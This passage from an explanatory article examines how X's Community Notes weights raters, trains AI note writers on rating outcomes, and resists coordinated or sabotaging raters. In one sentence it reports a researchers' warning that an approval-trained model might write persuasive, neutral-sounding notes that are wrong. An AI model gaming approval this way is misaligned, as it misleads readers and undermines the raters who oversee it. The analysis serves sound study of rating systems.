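This also protects some minority raters. Note A would probably stay at Needs More Ratings, which doesn't count toward anyone's score, so the 20 people who rejected it wouldn't be penalized. If X scored raters against the majority, it would count all 20 as wrong. However, the model that Truong and colleagues describe has only one dimension of viewpoint, and they note that people also differ by race, gender, age and income. A rater whose disagreements reflect one of these differences instead of the main political divide could still look inaccurate.

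Few notes appear because the method requires agreement across viewpoints. Truong and colleagues cite an analysis of notes from January 2021 to January 2025 in which 8.3% became Helpful, after an average delay of 26 hours. The method also needs far more ratings than preference training usually collects. In the dataset Truong and colleagues used, the average note had about 71 ratings and the average rater had rated about 115 notes, whereas MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have three to five judgments per pair.

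### Training AI writers on the ratings

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that write notes, while people still decide by their ratings which notes appear. The largest program is the Community Writer, from X's own Community Notes team, and the ratings shape it at several stages. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe four models behind it:

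- A model that chooses which posts to write about learns from whether earlier posts received a Helpful note.
- One of the two writing models, CN Grok, is a version of X's chatbot Grok with extra training on Community Notes data.
- The model that picks the best of up to three drafts learned to predict note statuses and the tags that raters attach.
- A deletion model watches incoming ratings and withdraws notes that are unlikely to become Helpful.

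The rater cutoff therefore also affects any model trained on the notes' final statuses. Raters below 0.66 influence that model's training labels only through the first round of scoring.

In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that became Helpful, while using 22% of all ratings. These figures come from Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes. They measure approval by the same raters whose approval guided the training, so they show that raters like the notes, but not that the notes are accurate. Li and colleagues, some of whom also work on Community Notes, had warned in 2025 that a model trained for approval might learn to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. An earlier study found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, which suggests that approval can be a good guide to accuracy,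 but the study predates the AI writers.

X treats the AI writers more like the raters in Hao and Duan's proposal than it treats its human raters. Each writer has a daily quota that depends on its recent hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes counted

The hit rate covers 14 days and excludes notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no final status. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Human writers would have a low hit rate of 1.4%, which is the 10.4% of their notes that become Helpful minus the 9.0% that become Not Helpful. A writer's influence therefore rises and falls with its record, as it would under a dynamic weight, but the quota controls how many notes it can propose rather than how much its judgments count.

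### Bias and manipulation in Community Notes

Truong and colleagues simulated notes and raters because nobody outside X can easily tell which real notes are helpful or which real raters are honest. They gave 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters known characteristics, generated about 1.84 million ratings, and ran X's published code to see whether it recovered those characteristics.

Sparse ratings caused problems even when every rater was honest. In a smaller test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With ratings as sparse as on the real site, it withheld roughly 40% in most conditions, and over 80% when raters varied widely in leniency. When the notes were highly polarized, almost 80% of the notes it published were unhelpful.

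The researchers then added bad raters who marked down any note they recognized as helpful. The cutoff removed most of them while they made up less than about 10% of the pool. At about 12%, the cutoff stopped working and the algorithm published none of the helpful notes. By then the bad raters had shifted the consensus so far that their ratings no longer counted as errors. Scoring raters against a result they help produce has this weakness, which appeared here long before the bad raters were a majority.

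Coordinated raters who marked down helpful notes from only one side had a narrower effect. At 20% of the pool, they cut the publication rate of that side's notes from about 20% to 1% and barely changed the other side's. Where honest raters were polarized or mostly rated one side's notes, coordinated raters making up as little as 5% of the pool could suppress 90% of the targeted helpful notes. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in one side's published notes, but the algorithm's estimates of which side a note belongs to can be inaccurate.

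These percentages depend on simulated behavior. In X's data, 5% of the roughly 1.15 million raters would be about 58,000 people, but a real campaign could need far fewer because it can concentrate on a few notes. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), an investigation by the Tow Center at Columbia University, describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark down a note on one of its own posts, about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had become Helpful within about three hours, but roughly a day later it went back to Needs More Ratings. The investigators found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another.

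The timing does not prove that the appeal caused the change, because other contributors could also rate the note and CJR does not report how many subscribers voted. But the case does show a gap in the incentives. Under the documented rule, marking down a note that is already Helpful does not affect the rater's score, because the rating came too late to be valid. The rating still counts toward the note's status if the rater has passed the cutoff. Someone can therefore earn influence with careful early ratings and use it in late campaigns without lowering their score.

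It is also unclear how many honest people the cutoff excludes. According to X's documentation, its conditions for note writers exclude "a small percentage" of raters, but the documentation gives no figure for the rater score. Truong and colleagues measured how many simulated bad raters the cutoff caught, but did not measure how many real dissenters it excludes.

### What paid raters report

The contractors who spoke to Cox described carelessness, AI use and sabotage. One said that people lose their jobs for using AI "all the time". Another admitted using it because they "just needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. A third, who has trained models for various companies, said they choose at random or deliberately pick the worst response. This contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating.

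These few anonymous accounts show that deliberate misreporting happens, but not how often. They also suggest that the threat of dismissal doesn't always prevent it. Sabotage should be the easiest behavior for accuracy-based weighting to catch, because a rater who often picks the worst response will fail hidden test questions. But weighting could give raters more reason to use AI. A strong model may match the reference answers better than a tired person would, and the rater would then gain weight for work they had not done. If many raters used the same model, they would also share its mistakes.

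None of the contractors Cox quotes describes an agreement target or changing an answer to match other raters, so their accounts neither confirm nor contradict the theory's prediction that such targets would encourage copying. The accounts also could not isolate the effect of weight, because a contractor who fails a review loses income as well as influence. The effect is hard to isolate in Community Notes too. Its raters are unpaid, but it combines influence with a visible score and permission to write notes, and raters choose which notes to rate. A company could separate these motives by keeping pay the same, telling a random half of its raters that agreement affects their influence, and comparing how often each half votes with the expected majority.
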